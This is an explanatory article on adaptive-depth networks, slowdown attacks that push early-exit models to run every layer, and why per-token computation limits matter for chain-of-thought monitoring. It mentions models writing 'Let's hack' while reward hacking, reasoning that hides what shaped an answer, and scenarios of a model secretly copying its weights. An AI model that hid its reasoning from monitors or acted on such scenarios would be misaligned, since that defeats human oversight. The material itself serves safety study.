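# Can adversarial inputs force adaptive-depth AI models to use their full computation?

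## How do adaptive models decide how much computation each input gets?

Adaptive-depth models are neural networks that spend more computation on some inputs than on others. An ordinary language model does about the same amount of work for every word it produces, whether the word completes "New York" or answers a sum. An adaptive-depth model also contains a gate, which is a test or small subnetwork that determines, for each input or each word, whether to continue, skip ahead or stop. Developers build such models to save time, electricity and money. Because the savings depend on the input, anyone who controls the input may be able to cancel them. Researchers call an input built to do this a slowdown attack. Such an attack can increase the operator's bill, and it may also weaken some arguments about the safety of language models, which rely on how little computation goes into each word.

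The main designs are early exit, mixture-of-depths and looped transformers. They control the amount of computation in different ways, so an attacker has to manipulate a different quantity in each.

### A 32-layer transformer

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32 layers. A token enters the stack as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and each layer adds a correction to the list. After the last layer, an output step turns the list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from those probabilities. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. The software then adds the new token to the text and runs another forward pass to produce the next one.

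Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. For attention, the layer multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. The result is softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where q is the query, K and V hold the keys and values, and d is the length of a key.

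An earlier token's keys and values don't change when new tokens arrive, so the software stores them, separately for each layer, in the key-value cache. To process the hundredth token of a text, Llama 2 7B runs it through 32 layers and, at each layer, reads the stored keys and values of the previous 99 tokens. The model first processes the prompt, many tokens at a time, in a phase called prefilling. It then works one token at a time in a phase called decoding.

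Many tokens do not seem to need every layer. Researchers can check this by applying the output step after each layer and noting where the top guess first matches the final one. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Position-Aware Depth Decay Decoding (D^3)*, found that this happened at layer 21 on average for Llama 2 7B, and at layer 53 of 80 for the largest Llama 2. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, tested a single programming prompt on the first Llama 7B and found that tokens needed an average of 23.45 of its 32 layers, so even a perfect gate that used no computation itself could have saved at most 26%. Their example also shows why good gates are hard to build. The word "for" at the start of a loop took all 32 layers, though a programmer would find it easy to predict. For another token, the top guess was "range" by layer 7, changed to something else between layers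 22 and 26, and then returned to "range".

### Early exit

An early-exit model has output steps at some or all of its intermediate layers. At each one, a gate computes a confidence score c and compares it with a threshold λ. If c ≥ λ, the model answers from that layer and skips the remaining layers for that token. Otherwise, it runs the next layer. If it reaches the last layer, it answers from there regardless of the score.

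The simplest score is the highest probability the model assigns to any option. *BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a threshold of 0.9, where the classifier stops as soon as one class reaches that probability. For text generation, *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) used the gap between the two highest probabilities instead. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, the gap is 0.05 and the model keeps computing.

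Entropy depends on the whole probability distribution. *BranchyNet* (2017) exits when the entropy of the prediction falls below a preset threshold. *DistrEE* (2025) gives the formula as −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. Four classes at 25% each have an entropy of 1.39 (with natural logarithms), the maximum for four classes. Probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would exit on the second prediction but continue to the next layer on the first.

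Zhou and colleagues objected to all scores of this type, because a shallow exit can be very confident and wrong. Their alternative, patience, ignores confidence and counts agreement. A counter goes up by one whenever an exit's top class is the same as the previous exit's, and drops to zero whenever it differs:

- countᵢ = countᵢ₋₁ + 1 if exits i and i−1 agree
- countᵢ = 0 if they disagree

The model counts how many times in a row a layer's prediction agrees with the previous layer's, and it stops when the count reaches a fixed number t. In the main experiments t was 6, so no input could leave before the seventh layer, since six agreements need seven predictions. One disagreement late in the sequence resets the count to zero, and the input may then go through every remaining layer. On ALBERT, a compact language model for classification, the method ran 1.57 times as fast as the full network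 and was slightly more accurate.

Schuster and colleagues also tried two scores that require less computation. One is the cosine similarity between the hidden states of successive layers, on the assumption that a state is finished once it stops changing. The other is a small trained classifier that predicts from the hidden state whether the current guess will match the final one. The gap between the top two probabilities usually saved the most layers. On news summaries, with a model whose decoder has 8 layers, it reduced the average number of layers used to 5.73 under a strict tolerance for changed output and to 2.62 under a looser one. But it requires scoring the full vocabulary at every layer, and under the strict tolerance the arithmetic per token more than doubled. Text generation was still 1.41 times as fast, because the scoring can run alongside the next layer. An attack can affect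 the number of layers, the amount of arithmetic and the running time by very different amounts.

The threshold λ controls the trade-off between speed and quality. Schuster and colleagues choose it with a statistical test on sample prompts, which lets them guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the early-exit output differs from the full model's by no more than a chosen amount on average. The guarantee assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the samples, which an attacker's prompts do not. It also covers only output quality and does not limit how many layers a prompt can use.

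### Mixture-of-depths

An early exit is final: once a token leaves the stack, it does not come back. In a mixture-of-depths model a token can skip one block (a layer, in the terms used above) and go through the next. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, put a router in front of each block that tokens may skip. The router multiplies the token's hidden state x by a learned list of weights w and adds up the products, which gives a single score, r = wᵀx. The block has a fixed capacity C, the number of tokens it will process from each sequence. The C tokens with the highest scores go through and the rest pass around it unchanged:

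- new state = x + r·f(x) for the C top-scoring tokens, where f is the block's attention and feed-forward work
- new state = x for all others

Multiplying by r lets training adjust the router, because the score then affects the model's predictions. In the best arrangement that Raposo and colleagues found, every other block had a router and processed only 256 of 2,048 tokens, or 12.5%. In a 32-layer stack, that means 16 blocks process every token and 16 process one token in eight. A token then uses 16 + 16 × 0.125 = 18 blocks on average, but it can use as few as 16 or as many as all 32. Raposo and colleagues saw some tokens go through every block, and a preliminary analysis linked frequent use of the blocks to predictions with higher entropy.

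In this form, total computation is constant because the developer sets C before training. The input can affect only which tokens get the places. But the rule cannot be applied as the model generates text, because whether token 500 is among the top 256 of 2,048 depends on the scores of tokens 501 to 2,048, which do not exist yet.

Raposo and colleagues tested two substitutes. The first adds a term to the training objective that pushes the router's output, scaled to between 0 and 1, above 0.5 for tokens in the top C and below 0.5 for the others. This changed the main language-modelling objective by about 0.2 to 0.3%. The second leaves the router unchanged and trains a small separate network to predict whether a token would be in the top C. This network reached an accuracy of 97% or more soon after training began, and switching to it reduced the models' quality only slightly.

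However, the switch changes the capacity from a hard limit in training to a typical share of tokens in use. With either substitute, the model judges each token separately against a fixed cut-off and doesn't count how many have already gone through. On ordinary text, about 12.5% of router outputs are above 0.5 because training pushed them there. The share could be higher on unusual text, unless the serving software enforces the quota separately.

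### Looped transformers

A looped transformer gets its depth by running the same layers repeatedly. *LT2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stack of N layers that runs T times before the model produces a token, so the token passes through N × T layers although the model stores only N. Other versions loop only the middle of the stack. For a token that gets k loops, *Not All Loops Cost the Same* (Du, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts a + bk + c layer applications, where the first a layers and the last c layers run once and the b layers between them form the loop. Huginn, an openly available looped model, has a = 2, b = 4 and c = 2. It stores eight layers, and at 32 loops each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

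The number of loops can be fixed or can vary by token. For the variable case Deng and colleagues describe a halting rule known as adaptive computation time. After each loop a small learned function turns the token's hidden state into a halting probability p between 0 and 1. The model adds these up, and the token stops at the first loop where

p₁ + p₂ + … ≥ 1 − ε,

with ε = 0.01. Suppose a token's halting probabilities are 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.25. The running total is 0.10, then 0.40, then 0.80, then 1.05, which passes 0.99, so the token stops after four loops. A token whose probability stays at 0.05 needs twenty. The small allowance ε is there so that a token can stop after a single loop. Each p is strictly less than 1, and with a threshold of exactly 1 every token would need at least two.

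If the probabilities are small enough, their sum may take a very long time to reach the stopping threshold, so developers set a loop cap, the maximum number of loops per token. Training also penalizes each extra loop. Without this penalty, a model could make every probability tiny and run every token up to the cap.

In practice, small changes in the rule's penalty can make a model always stop after one loop or always run to the cap. Deng and colleagues trained with a fixed T partly for this reason. Bae (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, instead trains routers that assign each token its number of loops.

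Some systems vary depth without using the input's content. Du and colleagues give prompt tokens fewer loops than generated ones, and their controller reduces the loops for prompt tokens further when requests have waited too long. Fan and colleagues keep ⌊L × αⁱ⌋ of a model's L layers for the i-th generated token, so with 32 layers and α = 0.999 the hundredth token gets 28. These schedules do not depend on the words, so an attacker cannot raise a token's depth by changing the wording.

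### Average depth and maximum depth

Developers usually report savings as an average. Take the 32-layer model with an early exit at layer 12, and suppose that 95% of tokens leave there while 5% run the full stack. The average is 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 32 = 13 layers, and the model skips 19 of every 32 layers, a saving of 59%. Changing the share of full-depth tokens gives the following:

| Share of tokens that run all 32 layers | Average layers per token | Layers saved | Deepest token |
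|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 62.5% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 12.02 | 62.4% | 32 |
| 5% | 13 | 59.4% | 32 |
| 100% | 32 | 0% | 32 |

The first two rows have nearly the same average, but no token gets more than 12 layers in one, while one token in a thousand gets 32 in the other. An average of 13 also doesn't mean that any token stopped at layer 13, though a model that stopped every token there would have the same average and a maximum of 13. To find the maximum, one has to look at the deepest token or the limit the deployment enforces. The bill depends mostly on the average, but any argument that a model cannot do much hidden work on a single token depends on the maximum.

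Waiting time falls between the average and the maximum computation per token. Servers process requests in batches, and Fan and colleagues point out that with confidence-based exits, the whole batch must wait for its slowest token. If 5% of tokens independently run all 32 layers, a batch of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one. The average wait is then about 23 layers, although the average token uses 13. Bae notes that reducing computation per token can even lower a busy server's total output.

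### What happens to the cache after an exit

Early exit causes a problem in text generation that it does not cause in classifiers. If token 40 exits at layer 12 and token 41 continues to layer 32, attention for token 41 at layer 13 requires token 40's key and value from that layer, which were never computed.

Schuster and colleagues copy token 40's hidden state at layer 12 into layers 13 through 32, and each of those layers computes a key and a value from it with its own matrices. This takes far less computation than running the layers in full. To isolate the effect of copying, they used an ideal gate that always exits at the first layer whose top prediction matches the final one. Their 8-layer decoder then averaged 1.53 layers per token and scored 38.24 on a standard measure of summary quality, against 38.32 for the full model. When they instead copied the finished keys and values upward,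 without using the upper layers' own matrices, the score fell to 23.02. Fan and colleagues saw a drop of about 20% from the same shortcut on a word-sorting task with Llama 2 7B. They also found that copying does more harm early in an answer than late.

*EE-LLM* (2023) computes the missing layers later. The software keeps a list of recent tokens with gaps in their cache and includes them in the next forward pass, which fills the gaps with properly computed entries. The model still produces each token early, but it does part of the skipped work afterwards. With copying, a token that exits at layer 12 never gets more than 12 layers of processing. With later computation, the deeper layers process that token after the model has chosen the next word, and the model can use the result when processing subsequent tokens.

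*River-LLM* (2026) describes two further options. A system can hide tokens with missing entries from the deeper layers, which loses context, or restrict where tokens may exit so that no entries are missing. According to *FlexEE* (2026), the usual remedies either add computation or distort meaning, which seems a fair summary of the trade-off. The problem is easier to handle in looped models because every loop uses the same layers. In Du and colleagues' serving system, each loop overwrites the previous loop's cache entry, and later tokens read the last entry written.

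### Shallow drafts with a full-depth check

Stopping early can greatly reduce accuracy. When Elhoushi and colleagues stopped Llama 2 7B at layer 16, its score on open-ended factual questions fell from 25.1% to nearly zero, and special training raised it only to about 4%. Their remedy, self-speculative decoding, uses the early exit to draft output and the remaining layers to check it.

With an exit at layer 12 and drafts of four tokens, the model first generates four tokens in a row using only layers 1 to 12. Layers 13 to 32 then process all four positions at once, starting from the states saved from the draft, and yield the token that the full model would have produced at each position. The software keeps the drafted tokens up to the first mismatch, inserts the full model's token there, and starts a new draft. Both stages share one cache because the lower layers are the same in each.

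The speedup comes from checking the draft tokens in parallel. Drafting four tokens takes 4 × 12 = 48 sequential layer steps and checking them takes 20 more, for a total of 68, compared with 4 × 32 = 128 for ordinary generation. Elhoushi and colleagues measured speedups between 1.34 and 2.16 times, depending on the model and task. If the first draft token is wrong, the same 68 steps yield only one token, which ordinary generation would have produced in 32. An input that makes the drafts wrong can therefore slow the system down, but it cannot make accepted tokens use more layers, because each one already gets the full 32-layer check.

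### What the attacker can see

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2025), in *Exploiting Efficiency Vulnerabilities in Dynamic Deep Learning Systems*, define the attacker's task as finding a small change to an input that makes the model do as much computation as possible. The difficulty depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and internal values and can calculate which change moves the gate's score furthest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the model from outside, for example by timing its replies or measuring its energy use. An attacker without white-box access can also try a transfer attack, building the input on a substitute model they can inspect and then sending it to the target in the hope that the two gates respond alike. Most of the published methods that Rathnasuriya and Yang surveyed assume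 white-box access.

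## Why might limited computation per token make a language model safer?

Slowdown attacks may matter for safety as well as cost because a common method of supervising language models relies on the model being unable to work out much while producing a single token.

Most leading language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It may contain intermediate results for a hard sum, or a plan, several attempts and some corrections for a programming task. Developers use automated monitors to read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, explains why this can work. It cites models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" when they exploited flaws in their training tasks.

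A model may write such things only out of habit, which further training could remove. For example, a penalty on long reasoning could teach the model to leave steps out. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's propensity to think out loud from its need to do so. They argue that a model cannot succeed on some tasks unless it writes its reasoning down. Whether this is true depends partly on how much computation the model can do per token.

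### From layers to readable text

The argument has four premises:

1. While producing one token, a model can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence.
2. Harder tasks need longer sequences, so the model has to write intermediate results down.
3. People or other models can understand what it writes.
4. The most dangerous things a model could do are hard in this sense.

The number of steps is limited because information inside a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Each layer uses results from the layer below it, including, through attention, what that lower layer computed for earlier tokens. Token 41 can therefore use what token 40 had computed by the end of layer 20 only from layer 21 onward. A chain of internal steps can cross from token to token, but it must keep moving up through the layers, so in a 32-layer model it ends after 32 layers, however long the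 text is. Results from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token that the model has just produced.

Each token of text carries little information. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, picks each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so one token carries at most 18 bits, while the model's hidden state holds 1,152 numbers. But writing tokens lets the model start again at layer 1 with an intermediate result to build on, and a model that writes 500 tokens gets 500 forward passes in a row. Korbak and colleagues compare the text to working memory.

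They say the text is readable because models learn to write by imitating enormous amounts of human writing, and so tend to use words as people do. They warn that this could change if developers train mainly on whether final answers are correct, which rewards text for being useful to the model but not for being clear to a reader.

They expect that a model would need to plan ahead to copy its own weights to another computer unnoticed, or to sabotage a project without detection. They leave open whether the most serious harms in general need difficult reasoning. Even if all four premises hold, it follows only that some of the reasoning behind a hard task will appear in the text, and the incriminating part might still be missing.

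### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers gives a rough estimate of how many sequential steps a model can take per token, but it is unclear what counts as a layer, and an attention layer does more in sequence than a single multiplication. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) borrowed a measure from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

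They treat the network as a circuit, which is a set of simple operations joined by wires. An operation may combine two numbers (by adding or multiplying them, or taking the larger or smaller) or apply a simple function to one number. Each operation counts as one step. The circuit's depth is the number of steps on the longest path from an input to an output. Operations that can happen side by side add nothing to one another's depth, so a sum of n numbers costs only ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps: the circuit adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. (The brackets mean rounding up.)

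Different circuits can compute the same function f, and the depth of f is that of the shallowest one:

depth(f) = min over circuits C of (longest path in C)

The minimum covers only circuits of reasonable size. Otherwise almost any function would count as shallow, because a gigantic lookup table could store an answer for every possible input. Nobody knows how to find the true minimum for a real network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound.

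Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron replaces negative results with zero.

- First hidden layer: one multiplication and one replacement step, so 2.
- Second hidden layer: one multiplication, two steps to add four numbers, and one replacement step, so 4.
- Output: one multiplication and two steps to add four numbers, so 3.

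The total is 9. The network has eight hidden neurons and does dozens of operations, but no path through it is longer than nine.

Opaque serial depth is the depth of the longest path between points in the computation that are marked as interpretable. In an ordinary language model every token is such a point, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning has the opaque serial depth of a single forward pass, even though it does far more sequential work than one that answers at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests for deciding which points to mark. One is whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point. The other is whether training pushed the content there to resemble human writing or mainly towards something else.

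They calculated bounds on depth by hand for Gemma 3. For the 1B model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the text. This is 4,490 steps at the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens. For the 27B model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, or 11,662 steps at its maximum of 131,072 tokens. The larger model has 27 times the parameters, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high, and doubling the length of its text adds just 20 steps.

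Other designs allow much longer unreadable paths. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the width of the hidden state, T the number of tokens, and R the number of reasoning steps. The formulas show how depth grows and leave out constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
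| Transformer that feeds hidden states back in as "thoughts" instead of writing text | R × L × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people cannot read | no limit |

### Redwood Research's version

Companies could easily disagree about what is interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, proposed a more specific rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They want developers to publish each model's opaque serial depth.

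Under their rule, the output at some point in the computation counts as readable if three conditions hold. The model must have learned in its initial training to produce material there that humans can understand, such as text, code or images. Developers must not have added outputs that didn't originate this way, such as new symbols or raw hidden states. They also must not have altered the model so that it treats the outputs as another kind of data, such as a code for its internal states.

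The rule classes tokens as readable based on where the text comes from, not whether anyone can follow it. If ordinary training gradually turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable and the depth stays low. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because it lets a developer calculate the depth from the design alone, before training begins. A low depth therefore supports the premise about limited steps but doesn't show that people can understand the text.

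They also allow more powerful operations: any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one. Several small steps can then merge, and the bound for Gemma 3 1B drops from 4,490 to 1,954. The model is the same in both cases, so figures from the two methods are not comparable with each other. For a standard transformer they give an approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width of the hidden state, and S is the number of tokens in the text. The logarithms come from the large sums inside matrix multiplication and attention. For Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, which is close to the detailed figure.

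For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 (2¹²) processing a text of 8,192 (2¹³) tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 12 + 13 + 17 = 78 steps, and the whole stack 32 × 78 = 2,496. Doubling the text's length adds 32 steps (about 1%) and doubling the width adds 128 (about 5%), while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. In practice, the measure therefore depends mostly on how many layers a token passes through.

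Ordinary scaling has increased depth slowly. Among open models, Sheffield and colleagues found that depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use, and they estimate that it would double every three to four years if past trends continued. None of the open models that reason in text has a depth above 17,000.

### What models can do without writing

A model with a depth of 2,496 can perform at most 2,496 operations in sequence. Most of these steps go into adding up long lists of numbers, so we can't infer from the depth alone what the model can accomplish. Researchers measure what models can accomplish separately, by making them answer immediately.

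*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests models on a puzzle with an adjustable number of reasoning steps. The model is given a list of connections that form a star, with several equally long branches extending from a centre. Given the node at the tip of one branch, it must name the first node on the path from the centre to that tip. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the connections from one end to the other. The researchers trained each model on branches of a single length and rewarded only the final answer. They counted a model as handling a given length if it did clearly better than guessing for at least one number of branches, which is well short of solving the puzzle reliably.

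| Model | Longest branch handled without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Small 8-layer transformer, trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after training on the puzzle | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given worked examples in the prompt | 7 |

When the researchers instead trained models to write out each step, the models solved branches of length 20, the longest attempted, after only 20 rounds of updates. The gap fits the claim that hard tasks push models to reason in text. However, Xu and colleagues could not train GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, on the puzzle, so seven is a lower bound on what it could learn.

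The ceiling also doesn't seem to come from a shortage of layers. Adding layers to the small transformer did not help. Models trained on branches of length five could handle lengths of up to eight, even though they failed to learn those lengths directly. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers managed at least 15 steps in one forward pass after training on easy and hard cases together. The models could not discover the method from right-or-wrong feedback alone. The implications for safety are mixed, because extra depth by itself may not produce longer hidden reasoning, but better training might produce it in models no deeper than today's.

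Other tests ask models to combine facts. To name the element whose atomic number is Nikola Tesla's age at death, a model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Researchers call each recall a hop. In 2024, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reported that models including GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts they had learned in training, though they sometimes succeeded when one fact was invented and the other real. In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, which used only real facts, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, better than the newer Opus 4.5.

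The skill still seems to come late in training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models had to give a person's birth year, which they could find only through another person. Every model scored above 99% on one-hop questions. On two-hop questions, only the largest models, with eight billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, got about half right, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of other text.

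These tasks are much simpler than planning a cyberattack, but a model can combine hidden reasoning with written reasoning. As *Physics of Language Models* points out, if each written step covered two hops instead of one, the same amount of text could carry reasoning twice as deep. A monitor would then see only every second step of the argument.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. For example, models often follow a hint in the prompt and then justify the answer on other grounds. Defenders of monitoring reply that this happens on easy questions, where the model has its answer before it writes the reasoning. On their view, the reasoning is trustworthy when the model needs to write it to reach the answer.

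*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) tested this reply. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's record. The researchers kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without written reasoning. They then removed one detail from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least a thousand answers with and without it. If, for example, the model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without, the detail must have influenced at least (50 − 40)/50 = 20% of the correct answers. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of them, and an entry about the thyroid hormone thyroxine at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never gave either detail as a reason.

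The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry influenced the answer mostly by shifting the model's written reasoning in ways that a reader could not see. To measure how much of the influence came after the reasoning, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the detail, held it fixed, and inserted the detail just before the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

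This is strong evidence against the simple rule that any reasoning a model needs for a task will be readable. It is weaker evidence about dangerous plans, since slightly biasing a diagnosis is unlike developing a scheme over many steps. Bürger and colleagues make the same distinction, suggesting that monitoring will work when a model must devote many consecutive forward passes mainly to the thing being monitored. They note that earlier experiments with near-perfect monitoring were probably of that kind. They have not tested this suggestion, and their own experiments involved harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters.

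Another reply is that developers can train for readability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that a training objective made models easier to monitor, including some whose reasoning had become harder to follow. It is unresolved whether the gains survive further training or hold up when a model tries to evade the monitor. Training also cannot restore information that the model never needed to write, and the paper acknowledges that models' growing ability to solve problems without written reasoning is already casting doubt on monitoring.

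Another objection is that a model can cause harm without hard reasoning, even if the text that hard reasoning produces is readable. A model that reviews payments could approve a fraudulent one with a single token. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the problem to grow as people trust models with more high-stakes work. But they argue, as do Sheffield and colleagues, that the worst outcomes need long sequences of thought. Setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company, for instance, means forming a plan and revising it as circumstances change. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about the world, so measuring a network cannot settle it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore asks developers who want to base a formal safety argument on monitoring to also test what the model can do without written reasoning,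 and show that it could not cause a catastrophe through single forward passes.

Finally, depth does not measure parallel work. A network that examines a million options side by side can have the same depth as one that examines a single option. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intended this, because transformers do a great deal of work in parallel but are limited in how many steps they can do in sequence. They add that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems cannot be solved by shallow circuits even with a great many parallel operations. An example is planning a series of actions when each changes the situation for the next. But these results apply as problems grow without limit. They do not show that any particular dangerous plan needs more than 2,496 steps, or 11,662, and neither group proposes a safe threshold.

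Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking both depth and the total computation done by any group of models that exchange information in unreadable form. They also found that depth can overstate the danger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers. This adds 12,200 steps on paper, but the operation has no learned parameters and could hardly hide a plan. Without it, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter. Depth comparisons are therefore more reliable between similar designs than between very different ones.

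### Which depth counts when depth varies

Korbak and colleagues made their argument for transformers in which every token passes through the same layers, so the depth of a forward pass is fixed for a given text length. With adaptive depth, it can vary from token to token. If the 32-layer model above can exit at layer 12, a token that exits there gets about 12 × 78 = 936 steps, while one that passes through all 32 layers gets 2,496.

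Looping can widen the range. Huginn, the looped model described earlier, passes a token through 20 layers at four loops and 132 at thirty-two. The approximation is proportional to the number of layers, so the depth rises more than sixfold with no change to the model's weights. Even a doubling would equal years of ordinary growth. This helps explain the alarm, described in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), that followed a report that OpenAI had looped the layers of GPT-6 Astra. Sharing one key-value cache across loops could raise the depth much further, because unreadable paths could then lengthen with every token.

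When a model's forward passes vary in length, Sheffield and colleagues consider the maximum depth used in practice the most important figure. They would also like to know roughly how depth is distributed and how deep the model could readily go while still working well. The maximum used in practice depends on the model's inputs, so a developer who measures it on ordinary traffic may miss the depth that an adversarial input could reach.

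## Can altered images or text make an early-exit network run every layer?

Altered images or text can make small early-exit classifiers, which choose one label from a list, run every layer. Between 2020 and 2023, several research groups made slight changes to images and sentences that removed most or all of the computational savings from early exits. They measured layers used, energy, speed and accuracy. None of them tested whether the extra layers let a network do anything harmful, so any link to safety is an inference.

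### The attacker's objective

Let x be an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and δ the attacker's small change to it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency*, write the attacker's problem as

maximise Exit(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Exit is the number of the layer where the network stops, and ε is the attacker's budget, the largest change allowed. The budget usually limits how much each pixel's value can change in an image, and it can limit how many words can be altered in a text.

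The exit layer is a whole number, which makes it hard to optimise directly. Brightening one pixel slightly will usually leave the exit where it was, say at layer 4, so the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped. Published attacks therefore use a substitute that varies smoothly. If Fᵢ(x) is the list of class probabilities at exit i, a typical substitute is

minimise Σᵢ L(Fᵢ(x + δ), u), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

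The sum covers every exit before the last. L is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution matches another, and u is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the m classes a probability of 1/m. L is smallest when the exit's prediction equals u, so minimising the sum pushes every early exit towards giving all classes the same probability.

A uniform prediction fails any sensible confidence test. With ten classes, its top probability is 0.10, the gap between its top two classes is zero, and its entropy is 2.30, the highest possible. But an attack can succeed with less uncertainty than this. If the threshold is 0.9, a top probability of 0.6 at every exit makes the network run every layer, and the top class can still be correct.

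A patience gate, which stops the network when enough exits in a row agree, requires a different attack. Suppose a network with two classes gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 at every layer. A confidence gate with a threshold of 0.9 never stops it, but the top class is always the same, so a patience gate that requires six agreements in a row stops it at layer 7. Now suppose the top class switches at every layer, each time with 99% confidence. The confidence gate stops the network at layer 1, while the patience gate lets it run every layer.

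Chen and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards disagreement. It gives each exit a target label hᵢ:

- hᵢ = the exit's top class, if that differs from hᵢ₋₁
- hᵢ = the exit's second choice, otherwise

The attack always gives neighbouring exits different targets and pushes each exit towards its own. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) makes the same distinction between attacks that lower confidence and attacks that break agreement between exits.

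One disagreement between layers can be enough to make the network run every layer. For example, if a 12-layer network exits after six agreements in a row and its first six layers predict the same class, the count is five after layer 6. If the top class changes at layer 7, the count resets to zero and can reach only five by layer 12, so the network runs to the end.

### ILFO and DeepSloth

In *ILFO*, Haque, Chauhan and colleagues (2020) present what they describe as the first attack on the energy use of an adaptive network. The attack uses the network's intermediate outputs as a stand-in for electricity consumption, because those outputs determine which parts of the network run and an attacker cannot directly calculate how a pixel affects consumption. Their project page, *ilfo project*, reports that the attack restored, at best, 100% of the computation that the network would otherwise have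 skipped. *GradAuto*, by Pan, Zheng and colleagues, reports that on SkipNet, an image classifier that skips blocks of layers, the attack restored more than 84% of the skipped computation on one standard set of images and 81% on another.

In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) then studied early exits specifically. Their attack, DeepSloth, uses the uniform objective above. They tested it on three standard image classifiers with added exits (VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet) and on MSDNet, which has exits by design. MSDNet's gate checks entropy, and the others check the top probability. The images came from CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

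To compare such different networks, Hong and colleagues introduced a measure called efficacy. They plot the share of test images that have exited against the fraction of the full computation used, and take the area under the curve. This is roughly the average fraction of the computation that the network skips, so a network that never exits early scores 0. If half the images exit after a quarter of the computation and the rest run to the end, the efficacy is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

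The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the usual 256 brightness levels. The results below are for gates tuned to lose no more than 5% of the network's best accuracy.

| Network | Exits | CIFAR-10 efficacy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Tiny ImageNet efficacy | Tiny ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 14 | 0.77 → 0.01 | 88% → 13% | 0.39 → 0.00 | 57% → 2% |
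| ResNet-56 | 27 | 0.52 → 0.00 | 87% → 19% | 0.25 → 0.00 | 51% → 7% |
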